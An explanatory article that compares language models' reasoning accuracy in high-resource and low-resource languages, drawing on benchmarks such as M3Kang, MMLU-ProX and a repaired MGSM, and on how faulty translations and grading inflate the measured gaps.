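# Reasoning Accuracy of Language Models in High-Resource and Low-Resource Languages

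## What does it mean for a model to reason worse in one language than another?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text and then produce text, such as answers, translations, computer code and solutions to mathematical problems. Most accept questions in dozens of languages but answer better in some than in others. A model that solves a problem in English may fail on the same problem in Swahili or Marathi, and accuracy tends to drop more for languages with little text on the Internet.

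For example, in a 2023 problem from the Kangaroo, a mathematics contest that more than six million schoolchildren enter each year, a boy named Leo draws a closed path on a rectangular box and then unfolds the box. Contestants must pick, from several drawings of unfolded boxes, the one that cannot be Leo's. In Swahili the problem begins "Leo amechora njia iliyofungwa kwenye prisma ya mstatili". The drawings and the right answer are the same in every language.

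*M3Kang* (Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, 2026) translated 1,747 Kangaroo problems into as many as 108 languages and tested models in 16 of them. Kimi-Thinking-2506, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered 50.5% of the problems correctly in English. It averaged 45.8% in high-resource languages, which have a lot of digital text, and 24.8% in low-resource languages, which have little, such as Swahili. Guessing among the five options would average 20%. The model's resource gap, the difference in its accuracy between high-resource and low-resource languages on the same problems, was therefore 21 percentage points. The gap for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was less than one point, so its size depends on the model as well as the language.

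The policy paper *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023) uses a similar phrase, "resourcedness gap," for the difference in how much text is available in each language. This difference is a possible cause of the difference in accuracy.

### How a model gets from a question to an answer

A model takes in text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and tokenizers split some languages into much smaller pieces than others. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) reports that when OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, the token count of a Hindi text fell from 90 to 31, while English texts shrank by a factor of only 1.1. A language's token premium is the number of extra tokens it needs compared with English for the same content. Speakers of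 a language with a high premium pay more and wait longer for the same answer.

In pretraining, the first of two training stages, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Nicholas and Bhatia give the example of a sentence that starts "I was a bad student, I used to skip". A trained model assigns a high probability to "class", a low one to "rope" and almost none to "clamoring". Much of the training text comes from the web, where English dominates, but developers choose different mixtures of languages. According to *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues, 2026), English makes up 90% of the pretraining data for the American OLMo models, 50% for the European EuroLLM and 40% for the Swiss Apertus.

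A pretrained model only continues text. In post-training, developers turn it into a system that answers questions by training it further on sample answers, on people's judgements of its replies and on problems whose solutions a program can check. English has had the larger share of post-training data too. OpenAI, for example, stated in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that most of the data for both stages was in English. But the two stages can favour different languages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well models command 30 languages, places Korean and Arabic in its top group because the leading laboratories put dedicated work into them, although both have fewer web pages than Czech or Indonesian.

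Models usually do better on mathematics if they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Torres-Camps and colleagues asked their models to write the reasoning and then one letter from A to E, and scored only the letter. They also translated the instructions, so a model given the Swahili problem received everything in Swahili.

That fixes the prompt language, which is the language of the question, but not the reasoning language, which is the language in which the model writes its chain of thought. A model may receive a question in Swahili and work through it in English, either by default or because the instructions require it. Researchers can also mix languages within the prompt. Burkert and colleagues kept their instructions in English and put only the test sentence in the other language, partly because many deployed systems do the same. Torres-Camps and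 colleagues translated each question into English and gave the model both versions. A wrong answer to a Swahili question may therefore come from misreading the question, from making mistakes in the steps that follow, or from both.

### Why the problems have to match

If a model scores 80% on a Danish school examination and 60% on an Icelandic one, Icelandic may be harder for the model, or the Icelandic examination may be harder. Using matched problems, meaning the same problems in every language, rules out the second explanation. Torres-Camps and colleagues reject comparisons based on an earlier collection of Kangaroo problems from four countries because each country chooses its own problems for the contest.

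Keeping the problems matched across languages is difficult because some translations fail. Torres-Camps and colleagues had software translate each problem back and discarded those that differed too much from the original. This left 1,575 of the 1,747 problems in Swahili and 410 in Lingala. The strictest comparison would use only the problems that survived in every language, but that set shrinks quickly as languages are added. If each of N problems survives translation into any one language with probability p, independently of the other languages, about N × p^L survive in all L languages. With p at 0.9 and 16 languages, about 324 of 1,747 problems would remain. The team instead used a separate subset for each language and checked whether models scored the same in English on that subset as on the full set. For Estonian, Lithuanian, Lingala and Tsonga, the most capable models did not, so the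 team left those four out of its comparison of languages.

Enevoldsen and colleagues instead match problems using 100 templates, which are school word problems with blanks for names and numbers. Native speakers translate each template into 15 languages, adapting currencies, units and cultural references, but the sequence of calculations stays the same. Filling in each template 20 times per language gives 30,000 problems.

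Comparisons between languages usually use mathematics because its answers do not depend on where the question comes from. Medical answers may, because recommended drugs, and the tests a doctor should order before prescribing them, differ between regions, as Enevoldsen and colleagues point out. A program can also check a numerical answer without judging style. School arithmetic has the added advantage that the sums are easy, so most of the difficulty lies in working out which sums to do.

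Word problems test a narrow ability. A model can do well on them in a language and still command the language poorly, and Enevoldsen and colleagues warn against reading a high score as general ability. Burkert and colleagues also found uneven abilities when they asked models whether single sentences, which linguists had picked to be difficult, contained grammatical errors. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, yet many of the same models translated competently. Reasoning accuracy, fluency and grammatical knowledge are separate quantities, so the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages may differ from one to another.

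### Measuring a language's share of the web

Developers of closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's own service, seldom publish how much of the training text was in each language. Researchers therefore use each language's share of the web as a proxy, and two organisations supply most of the figures.

W3Techs, a survey service, counts websites, so a site with ten pages counts as much as a site with a million. According to its *Technologies Overview*, it leaves out empty and duplicate sites and treats all subdomains as part of one site, so all the blogs hosted under wordpress.com count as one. Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly copies a large part of the public web and gives the copies away, counts pages. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages, and it labels their languages with a program called Compact Language Detector 2. Page counts are probably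 closer to what models read, since developers build many training collections from these crawls. Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026) stress in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* that neither measure counts tokens.

English has the largest share of both websites and crawled pages. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) gives it 49.5% of websites in mid-August 2026, up from 49.2% a year earlier, and lists Spanish second with 6.0%. Mortazavi and colleagues put English at 40.6% of pages in Common Crawl's July 2026 crawl. W3Techs' *Usage of Swahili as content language broken down by server-side programming languages* (2026) gives Swahili's share of websites in July only as "less than 0.1%". Torres-Camps and colleagues had estimated 0.0017% from W3Techs' more detailed charts in 2025, or roughly one Swahili website for every 29,000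 in English. Swahili is the most widely spoken indigenous language of Africa, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), which also found that all African languages together make up less than 0.5% of the non-English documents in FineWeb2, a large web collection, compared with 13.3% for Russian.

Numbers of speakers explain little of this. The first two columns of figures in the table come from Burkert and colleagues, who used an early 2026 crawl and counted both first- and second-language speakers. The last column converts the shares into pages per thousand speakers, assuming a crawl the size of the October 2026 one.

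| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of crawled pages | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500 or more | 41.06% | about 590 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 38 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 12 |
| Korean | 80 | 0.84% | 230 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 3 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | 5 |
| Tigrinya | 10 | 0.001% | 2 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049% | 1,400 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | 2,200 |

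Tamil and Basque have the same share of web pages, though Tamil has more than a hundred times as many speakers. Icelandic has more pages per speaker than English, but models still have little Icelandic text to learn from because the total is small. Tagalog has so few pages partly because much of the Philippine web is in English.

The line between high-resource and low-resource languages is a convention. Torres-Camps and colleagues call a language high-resource if it accounts for at least 1% of websites, mid-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Kazemi and colleagues also put the lower line at 0.1%, a level that only 38 of the world's more than 7,000 languages exceeded in 2024. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applies the same 1% and 0.1% cut-offs to Common Crawl pages instead of websites, which moves Indonesian from mid-resource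 to high-resource. Bengali is mid-resource by page count, but the nine-language test set MultiJail lists it as low-resource. Enevoldsen and colleagues avoid cut-offs and use the logarithm of each language's page count, which suits quantities that span several powers of ten.

### Points, percentiles and log-odds

The simplest way to state a gap is in percentage points. If a model solves 60% of the problems in English and 45% in Swahili, the gap is 15 points.

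A model's percentile rank is the share of human test-takers its score would beat. Torres-Camps and colleagues had the results of more than 68,000 young people who sat the 2024 Kangaroo contest in Catalonia. On one of the contest's eight levels, Kimi-Thinking-2506 would have ranked above 93.6% of them in high-resource languages and above 41.5% in low-resource ones. Percentiles depend on how closely human scores cluster. Where many pupils have nearly the same score, a few more wrong answers can lower a model's rank by dozens of percentile points.

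Log-odds are less familiar. If p is the proportion of right answers, then

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)),

the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. An accuracy of 60% gives 0.41 and one of 45% gives −0.20, so the 15-point gap above is a gap of 0.61 in log-odds. Accuracy stops at 100%, but log-odds have no ceiling, and a point gained near the top counts for more than a point gained in the middle. Moving from 50% to 51% adds 0.04, and moving from 98% to 99% adds 0.70.

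Whether the gap between two languages is smaller in one model than in another can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a small hypothetical model scores 50% in English and 30% in Swahili, and a larger one scores 98% and 92%. The gap is 20 percentage points for the smaller model and 6 for the larger one, but in log-odds it grows from 0.85 to 1.45. This is because the larger model makes four times as many mistakes in Swahili as in English, while the smaller one makes only 1.4 times as many. Percentage points are the better measure of how many more wrong answers a Swahili speaker will get. Enevoldsen and colleagues use log-odds, which lets them compare the effect of language with that of model size.

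To ask whether accuracy follows web share across many languages, researchers often use a rank correlation, usually Spearman's. They put the languages in order twice, once by web share and once by accuracy, and measure how far the two orders agree. With n languages, no ties, and d the difference between a language's two positions,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's ρ is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose the languages, in order of web share, are English, Spanish, Catalan, Swahili and Maltese. If ranking them by a model's accuracy swaps only Swahili and Maltese, the sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) is 2 and ρ is 0.9. ρ depends only on rank order, so the large gap in web share between English and Swahili counts as a difference of three ranks.

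## How large is the gap in scores and in percentiles?

On translated Kangaroo problems, seven models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.8 and 21 percentage points lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. In a ranking against Catalan pupils, the model with the largest gap lost an average of about 50 percentile points. These figures come from M3Kang, the collection of problems that Torres-Camps and colleagues built at Qualcomm AI Research.

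### Choosing and translating the problems

The Catalan Mathematical Society (Societat Catalana de Matemàtiques) organises the Kangaroo in Catalonia and supplied both the problems and the pupils' results. According to its leaflet *Què és la prova Cangur?* ("What is the Kangaroo test?", 2026), each school year from the fifth year of primary school upwards has its own test, though some questions appear in more than one. A test has 24 or 30 problems, each with five answer options.

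Torres-Camps and colleagues started with the Catalan test papers from 2007 to 2024. They drew a box around each problem by hand and dropped problems with Catalan-specific terms in the drawing or the answer options. When a problem appeared in several tests, they kept the copy from the youngest year. Software translated the problems into English, and reviewers checked every English version against the Catalan and removed 42 mistranslations. That left 1,747 problems, 932 of them with a figure.

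Checking 106 more languages by hand was impractical, so the team used a back-translation filter. After software translated a problem into Swahili, for example, four other programs translated it back into the original language. The team compared each result with the original using chrF++, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short strings of characters and words two texts share. They discarded the problem if the highest of the four scores was below 0.625. They used the highest score so that one poor program would not cause them to reject a good translation.

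The filter's threshold rests partly on the team's judgement that a chrF++ of 0.5 against a professional translation marks a good machine translation. On a public collection of professional translations, that score was typically about 0.8 times the back-translation score, so the threshold was set at 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. People then rated 140 translations in Spanish, French, Korean and Basque. Their ratings correlated with the filter's scores at between 0.73 (Korean) and 0.87 (Spanish), and very few bad translations passed. Some must still have got through, and these would make the gap look larger than it is.

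The team picked 16 of the 108 languages for testing. They left out four because the surviving problems were not equally difficult. The table gives each language's percentage of websites.

| Band | Share of websites | Languages compared | Languages left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 1% or more | English (49.2), Spanish (6.0), German (5.9), French (4.4), Turkish (1.7), Chinese (1.1), Vietnamese (1.03) | none |
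| Mid-resource | 0.1% to 1% | Indonesian (0.98), Catalan (0.10) | Lithuanian (0.17), Estonian (0.10) |
| Low-resource | below 0.1% | Afrikaans (0.0025), Swahili (0.0017), Maltese (0.00043) | Lingala (0.000016), Tsonga (0.000006) |

The low-resource scores therefore describe only three languages, and machine translation handles all three unusually well. The filter kept between 1,575 and 1,614 of the 1,747 problems in each, more than in German (1,420) or Chinese (1,396), and it kept 290 in Yoruba. The exclusions also removed the two languages with the smallest share of the web, and no tested language has a share between 0.0025% and 0.1%. Chinese is the only one of the 12 languages that does not use the Latin alphabet. The only others in the full collection of 108 are Japanese, Korean and Arabic, so the study provides no evidence on languages such as Hindi or Amharic.

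### Scores in each band

The models were vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Each received a picture of the translated problem together with its text, and the team averaged accuracy over three runs. The table orders the open-weight models, which anyone can download, by size, measured as the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). The developers of the three closed models have not disclosed their parameter counts.

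| Model | Parameters (billions) | English | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource | Gap, high minus low | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.8 | 30.3% | 25.7% | 25.6% | 19.4% | 6.3 | all |
| Phi-4 multimodal | 5.6 | 28.8% | 23.7% | 22.9% | 21.3% | 2.4 | 65% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.3 | 40.0% | 32.1% | 30.1% | 22.0% | 10.1 | 83% |
| Kimi-Thinking-2506 | 16.4 | 50.5% | 45.8% | 46.7% | 24.8% | 21.0 | 81% |
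| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 43.7% | 41.5% | 43.7% | 36.7% | 4.8 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | undisclosed | 67.1% | 63.3% | 63.7% | 59.2% | 4.1 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 76.4% | 76.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 0.8 | 1% |

Kimi-Thinking-2506 (full name Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking-2506) is a small vision model. These results do not apply to the much larger language models that Moonshot AI also makes under the Kimi name.

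As models get stronger, the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages first widens and then closes. It starts small because the weakest models score little above the 20% expected from guessing even in English, so their scores have little room to fall in Swahili. Qwen-2.5-3B, for example, scores 25.7% in high-resource languages and no better than chance in low-resource ones, so its gap of 6.3 points is about as large as it could be.

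The last column of the table allows for this. Suppose a model solves a proportion k of the problems and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy a is then

a = k + (1 − k)/5, so k = (a − 0.2)/0.8.

For Kimi-Thinking-2506, k is 32% in high-resource languages and 6% in low-resource ones, and for Qwen-2.5-7B it is 15% and 2.5%. Both models can solve about four-fifths fewer problems in low-resource languages. The gap in points is about twice as large for Kimi-Thinking-2506 because it can solve about twice as many problems in high-resource languages. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, k is 70% in high-resource languages and 69% in low-resource ones.

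These proportions are approximate because real models do not guess at random on every question they cannot solve. Log-odds, which do not correct for guessing, reverse the order of the three models with the largest relative losses. The log-odds gap is 0.94 for Kimi-Thinking-2506, 0.52 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.36 for Qwen-2.5-3B. The closed models have smaller gaps on this scale too, at 0.20 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Phi-4, which is close to chance even in high-resource languages, has a gap of 0.14.

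A model's ability in English does not determine the size of its gap. Kimi-Thinking-2506 beats GPT-4o by 7 points in English and trails it by 12 in low-resource languages. The three models with the smallest relative losses are all closed. They may lose less because they are larger or because their developers trained them on more text in more languages, but the table cannot separate these explanations.

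Differences of a point or two mean little. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.8-point gap is about the size of the uncertainty reported for the two scores (0.4 and 0.5 points). Its lowest score is in the mid-resource band, 2.7 points below its high-resource score. That band contains only two languages, one of which is Catalan, the language in which the contest's organisers wrote the problems.

Some models also lose marks for formatting, because the scoring program counts any reply without a letter followed by a bracket as wrong. Google's three Gemma models scored below 20% even in English for this reason and were not tested in other languages. Formatting failures could also lower small models' scores in low-resource languages.

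The benchmark may also understate the gap in reading and reasoning, because more than half the problems have a figure, and a model that misreads a figure probably fails the problem in every language. All the models that beat chance did better on text-only problems, but the team made this comparison only in English, so the size of the effect on the gap is unknown.

Across the 12 languages, accuracy followed web share closely for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rank correlation was stronger for smaller models. With only 12 languages, Spearman's ρ must exceed about 0.59 to be significant at the 5% level. The ranks are also uncertain where shares are nearly equal, as with Chinese (1.1%) and Vietnamese (1.03%), and they ignore the size of differences. Catalan and Afrikaans are also one rank apart, although Catalan has forty times the share.

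### From scores to percentiles

The team compared the models with 68,000 Catalan pupils aged 10 to 18, whose results cover 114 problems from the 2024 contest. The eight levels, numbered 0 to 7, appear to match the eight school years that take part, so level 3 would be for pupils aged 13 or 14.

The contest deducts marks for wrong answers, so pupils leave some questions blank, but the models had to answer every question. To compare them, the team gave each pupil one point for a right answer and a fifth of a point for a blank, which is what random guessing would earn on average. A pupil with 8 right, 2 wrong and 4 blank answers scores 8.8 out of 14. This probably helps the models a little, because a pupil who could rule out one or two options would do better than random guessing.

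The pupils are not a random sample of their age group either. The 2026 contest had more than 115,000 participants, according to the Societat Catalana de Matemàtiques' *Kangaroo 2026 SCM*, but schools may choose to use the problems only as a classroom activity. A percentile rank therefore compares a model only with pupils whose schools entered the contest.

The next table gives the percentile ranks that Kimi-Thinking-2506 would have reached at each level.

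| Level | English | High-resource | Low-resource | Drop, high to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3 | 36.8 | 11.0 | 25.8 |
| 1 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 14.5 | 41.8 |
| 2 | 73.8 | 64.4 | 19.2 | 45.2 |
| 3 | 96.9 | 93.6 | 41.5 | 52.1 |
| 4 | 95.3 | 91.2 | 33.7 | 57.5 |
| 5 | 94.5 | 89.3 | 24.0 | 65.3 |
| 6 | 95.4 | 88.1 | 18.0 | 70.1 |
| 7 | 78.1 | 66.2 | 21.2 | 45.0 |

Torres-Camps and colleagues summarise the drop as roughly 40 to 60 percentile points. The drop is in that range at five of the eight levels, but it varies from 26 points at level 0 to 70 at level 6. At level 3 the model falls from near the top of the contest to just below the middle, and at level 6 it falls from the top eighth to the bottom fifth.

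The drop is smallest at level 0 partly because the model ranks low there even in English. Tests for younger pupils contain more problems with figures, many of which mainly require seeing what is in a drawing. In the 2024 contest, pupils did better on problems with figures than on text-only ones, while the models did worse.

A score gap of 21 points can cost 50 or more percentile points because most pupils have similar scores. Suppose that scores at one level follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely they spread. A model with score x then has the percentile rank

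P = Φ((x − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The 93.6th percentile is 1.52 standard deviations above the mean and the 41.5th is 0.21 below it. If Kimi-Thinking-2506 lost 21 points at level 3, as it did on average over all the problems, those two ranks imply a σ of about 12 points.

With that σ, a 5-point drop in score would move a model from the 50th percentile of pupils to the 34th. The same drop would move a model from the 99.7th percentile only to the 99.0th, because few pupils have scores that high. On average, the first model would fall about 3.2 percentile points for each point lost, and the second about 0.14.

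GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 have almost the same score gap, at 4.8 and 4.1 points. Averaged over the eight levels, however, GPT-4o loses 10 percentile points and Claude Sonnet 4 loses fewer than 4, because GPT-4o mostly ranks among ordinary contestants and Claude Sonnet 4 near the top. The average loss is 14 percentile points for Qwen-2.5-3B, 25 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 50 for Kimi-Thinking-2506.

For models as strong as Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores are a better guide to the gap than percentile ranks. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks above the 99th percentile at levels 3 to 7 in both high-resource and low-resource languages. Its scores show that the gap is small, but its ranks would look similar even if the gap were larger, since a model ranked that high could lose 5 points and still beat about 99% of pupils. Its mid-resource score is 2.7 points below its high-resource score, yet its mid-resource rank is the same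 or higher at seven of the eight levels.

The percentiles also rest on few problems. If the 114 problems were spread evenly over the eight levels, each level would have about 14, and one problem would be worth 7 percentage points. A 21-point loss would then mean three more wrong answers. The ranks at any one level are therefore imprecise, and the average over all eight is more reliable.

### Translating the question into English first

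The team also tested ways of reducing the gap, using the two Qwen models. The simplest was to give the model an English translation alongside the original question. The team produced the translations with three sizes of NLLB, a family of open-weight translation models from Meta that covers about 200 languages.

This cut the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages from 7.1 to 2.5 points for Qwen-2.5-3B and from 12.3 to 3.1 points for Qwen-2.5-7B. Accuracy came close to the models' level in English. A larger translator helped only slightly. The starting gaps differ from the 6.3 and 10.1 points in the main results, perhaps because the experiment used different runs or a different set of languages.

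Two more elaborate methods did worse. One repeated the procedure with English, Spanish, German and French versions and took a majority vote among the answers. The other, activation steering, needs no translator. It adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations (the values it computes while processing text) to make them resemble those for English. It then reverses the shift in later stages of the computation. Steering helped only slightly, and only in low-resource languages. Qwen-2.5-7B with steering scored well below the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B with a translator.

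Torres-Camps and colleagues conclude that small models mainly fail to understand questions in low-resource languages, and that reasoning is less of a problem. The result supports this, since the extra English text doesn't help with the mathematics. But the experiment favours translation, because it includes machine-translated problems only if at least one of four programs, including the largest NLLB model, could translate them back into something close to the original. A question typed by a Swahili speaker hasn't been filtered this way, so a translator may do worse on it.

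The experiment covers only two small models from one family. It does not show how much translation would help Kimi-Thinking-2506, which has the largest gap.

### A second measure: examination questions in 29 languages

M3Kang covers only mathematics and logic. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a similar gap appears in other subjects, using 11,829 exam-style questions in 29 languages. The questions come from MMLU-Pro, an English test, and span 14 disciplines, including law. Most have ten answer options, so guessing gives about 10% accuracy.

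Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 drafted each translation, criticised its own draft and revised it. A model from another developer then checked for serious errors. Professional translators rated samples in 15 languages, and average accuracy was at least 4 out of 5 in each, including 4.70 in Chinese, 4.36 in Swahili and 4.06 in Yoruba. The team tested 36 models, giving each five worked examples before the question.

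| Model | English | Swahili | Gap, English minus Swahili | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.2% | 16.2% | 43.0 | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.3% | 6.9% | 56.4 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.6% | 29.0% | 39.6 | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.8% | 46.4% | 25.4 | 26.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.7% | 49.0% | 16.7 | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 80.7% | 70.8% | 9.9 | 36.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8% | 71.9% | 7.9 | 43.2% |
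| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5% | 75.0% | 4.5 | 58.6% |

As on the Kangaroo problems, the gap widens and then narrows. It is largest for Qwen3-8B, which does better than Qwen3-4B in English but worse in Swahili. The strongest models of 2025 scored 4 to 10 points lower in Swahili than in English, but every model in the table scored at least 20 points lower in Wolof. Neither study includes models from after 2025.

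Some of the lowest scores are hard to interpret as measures of reasoning. A model that guessed would get about 10%, so Qwen3-8B's 1.3% in Wolof probably means that most of its replies contained no usable answer. The worked examples also made a large difference to weaker models. Removing them lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 46.4% to 27.4% in Swahili and from 26.1% to 2.1% in Wolof, and widened its gap between English and Swahili from 25 points to 37. GPT-4.1's scores in both languages changed by less than two points. The gap measured for a weak model therefore depends a good deal on the test setup.

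Exam questions also test both knowledge and reasoning. A model may miss a law question because it fails to recall the relevant fact, which may be easier to recall when the question is in English. Xuan and colleagues had no results from people who took the same test, so their score gaps cannot be converted to percentiles.

An average across low-resource languages can hide large differences between them. Xuan and colleagues class Nepali, Marathi, Telugu and Wolof as low-resource. Qwen3-235B in thinking mode scored 78.1% in Nepali, 78.5% in Marathi and 77.9% in Telugu, all within 3 points of its English score, but its Wolof score was 44 points below English. Afrikaans and Swahili, two of the three low-resource languages in M3Kang, have similar shares of the web, but the same model scored 80.6% in Afrikaans and 70.8% in Swahili.

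## How much of the measured gap comes from faulty tests?

Some of the accuracy that models lose outside English comes from faulty tests. A translator may change a quantity, so a model that reasons correctly gets an answer that doesn't match the answer key. Translators may resolve an ambiguous English problem in different ways. A grading program may misread a correct answer because French and Bengali format numbers differently from English. A model may also solve a problem but fail to present the answer as instructed, which happens more often in some languages than in others.

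The share of the gap that comes from errors in the tests varies from one test to another. In one widely used set of arithmetic problems, such errors account for nearly the whole gap in the strongest models of 2025. In other tests, gaps remain after native speakers have checked the text.

### Repairing a popular arithmetic test

Multilingual Grade School Math (MGSM), a test on which model developers often report scores, contains 250 English word problems and professional translations of them into ten languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), Peter, Vilar and colleagues at Google ran 11 models on the original version and graded the answers with a program from Kaggle, a data-science website. All 11 scored at least 94% in English and lower in every other language.

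GPT-5 scored 95.2% in Swahili but only 80.0% in French, even though French has more than two thousand times as many websites. Five models, including the strongest ones, did worse in French than in any other language. A shortage of training text can't explain the low French scores, so the team examined the test problems.

Even the problems translated by people contained mistakes. One English problem asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts, but the German version asks how many are. In another, an orange costs 5 less than a watermelon in English but 5 times less in German. Not every mistake did harm. When one translation replaced Tuesday with Thursday, most models still worked out what the problem meant and solved it.

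Some of the English problems were faulty too, and the team changed 22 of the 250. In one, Adrien earns $40,000, which is 30 percent more than Lylah, so Lylah earns about $30,769. The official answer of $95,200 is instead based on Lylah earning 30 percent less than Adrien, or $28,000. A model that follows the text gets a final total of about $99,077 and is marked wrong. Most of the other English changes removed ambiguities, such as whether "2 times more" shells means twice or three times as many.

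To find bad translations without reading everything by hand, the team gave every problem to several models. If most of the strong models failed on a translation, Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslated the problem and Gemini checked that the new version kept all the relevant facts. If the models also failed on the new version, the team retranslated it again or reworded the English.

The grading program also needed repair. It deleted all commas, treated a dot as a decimal point and took the last number after the word "Answer" or its translation. It therefore read 2.000, a common way to write two thousand in continental Europe, as 2, and read ten dollars written as 10,00 as 1000. The new program takes the last number in the reply, drops two final zeros after a comma or dot, and deletes any other separators. This works on MGSM because every answer is a whole number, but Peter and colleagues warn against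 using the program unchanged on other tests. They also converted Bengali numerals to the digits used in English. Regrading alone raised the Bengali score of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, from 45.2% to 86.4%.

The next table gives accuracy in percent before and after both repairs. GPT OSS 20B and Gemma 3 12B are smaller open-weight models, with about 20 billion and 12 billion parameters.

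| Language | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT OSS 20B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.6 → 99.6 | 97.6 → 99.6 | 97.6 → 99.6 | 94.4 → 97.2 |
| Spanish | 92.4 → 99.6 | 92.0 → 98.8 | 91.6 → 98.4 | 88.4 → 94.8 |
| German | 93.6 → 100.0 | 93.6 → 99.6 | 92.0 → 98.8 | 87.2 → 93.6 |
| French | 82.4 → 98.8 | 80.0 → 98.4 | 84.4 → 97.6 | 79.2 → 93.2 |
| Japanese | 92.0 → 100.0 | 91.2 → 100.0 | 86.8 → 95.2 | 81.2 → 87.6 |
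| Russian | 95.2 → 99.6 | 95.2 → 99.6 | 95.6 → 98.8 | 90.0 → 94.4 |
| Chinese | 93.6 → 99.6 | 94.0 → 100.0 | 91.2 → 99.2 | 85.6 → 89.6 |
| Thai | 95.6 → 100.0 | 94.0 → 98.8 | 92.0 → 95.6 | 88.0 → 89.6 |
| Bengali | 90.4 → 98.8 | 94.4 → 99.2 | 82.4 → 94.8 | 74.0 → 85.6 |
| Telugu | 92.8 → 99.2 | 92.4 → 99.6 | 88.4 → 98.0 | 83.2 → 90.4 |
| Swahili | 94.4 → 99.2 | 95.2 → 98.4 | 75.6 → 81.2 | 81.2 → 85.2 |

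The gap nearly disappeared for the strongest models. The difference between a model's best and worst languages fell to 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.6 for GPT-5 and 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none of them scored highest in English. Better grading accounted for 10 points of GPT-5's 18.4-point gain in French, and corrected problems accounted for the other 8.4.

In the smaller models, faulty tests explain much more of the gap in French, a high-resource language, than in Swahili, a low-resource one. Gemma 3 12B trailed its own English score by 15.2 points in French before the repairs and by 4.0 afterwards. Its Swahili gap only fell from 13.2 points to 12.0, and GPT OSS 20B's Swahili gap fell from 22.0 to 18.4.

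The near-perfect scores are also weak evidence that the strongest models reason equally well in every language. On the repaired test, GPT-5 got one problem wrong in English and four in Swahili, too few errors to compare. Peter and colleagues call MGSM saturated and expect that harder tests might still reveal large gaps.

The repair method is biased because it rewrites only the problems that strong models get wrong, which can only raise scores. If the models had misunderstood a problem that was well translated into Swahili, the procedure would have replaced it with a version they understood and hidden a real gap. The French regrading avoids this bias because it didn't change the problems, and the German mistakes are clearly mistakes. But we can't tell from the table how many of the rewritten Swahili and Telugu problems were faulty to begin with.

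### What a mistranslation costs

Translation errors affect scores more when a machine translated the test and nobody checked the result. *EU20* consists of five English tests that the translation service DeepL translated into 20 European Union languages. To estimate the effect of its translation errors, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, first had professional translators mark the errors in 225 passages, 25 in each of nine languages. They then had four language models mark errors as well. GPT-5.2's annotations matched the translators' most closely, though they often differed on which words were wrong.

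The errors could be serious. A French version moved a historical period from CE to BCE. In a Slovenian question about morality, two different answer options became identical.

The team then used 651 translated questions, which eight open-weight models had also answered in English. They fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the log-odds of a right answer and converts them to a probability with the function σ:

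Pr(right in translation) = σ(β₁T + β₂S + β₃E + C).

T is 1 if the translation contains an error, S is 1 if the English original has a defect, and E is 1 if the same model got the English question right; each is 0 otherwise. C adjusts for the language, the test and the model. Including E matters because a model is likely to get a hard question wrong in any language, even if the translation is good.

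An error in the translation lowered the chance of a right answer by 5.6 to 7.5 points, depending on which model had marked the errors. If the analysis included only questions that the model had solved in English, the loss was 6.1 to 10.7 points. GPT-5.2 found errors in 63% of the translations, at a cost of 6.8 points each, so errors lowered overall accuracy by about

0.63 × 6.8 ≈ 4.3 points.

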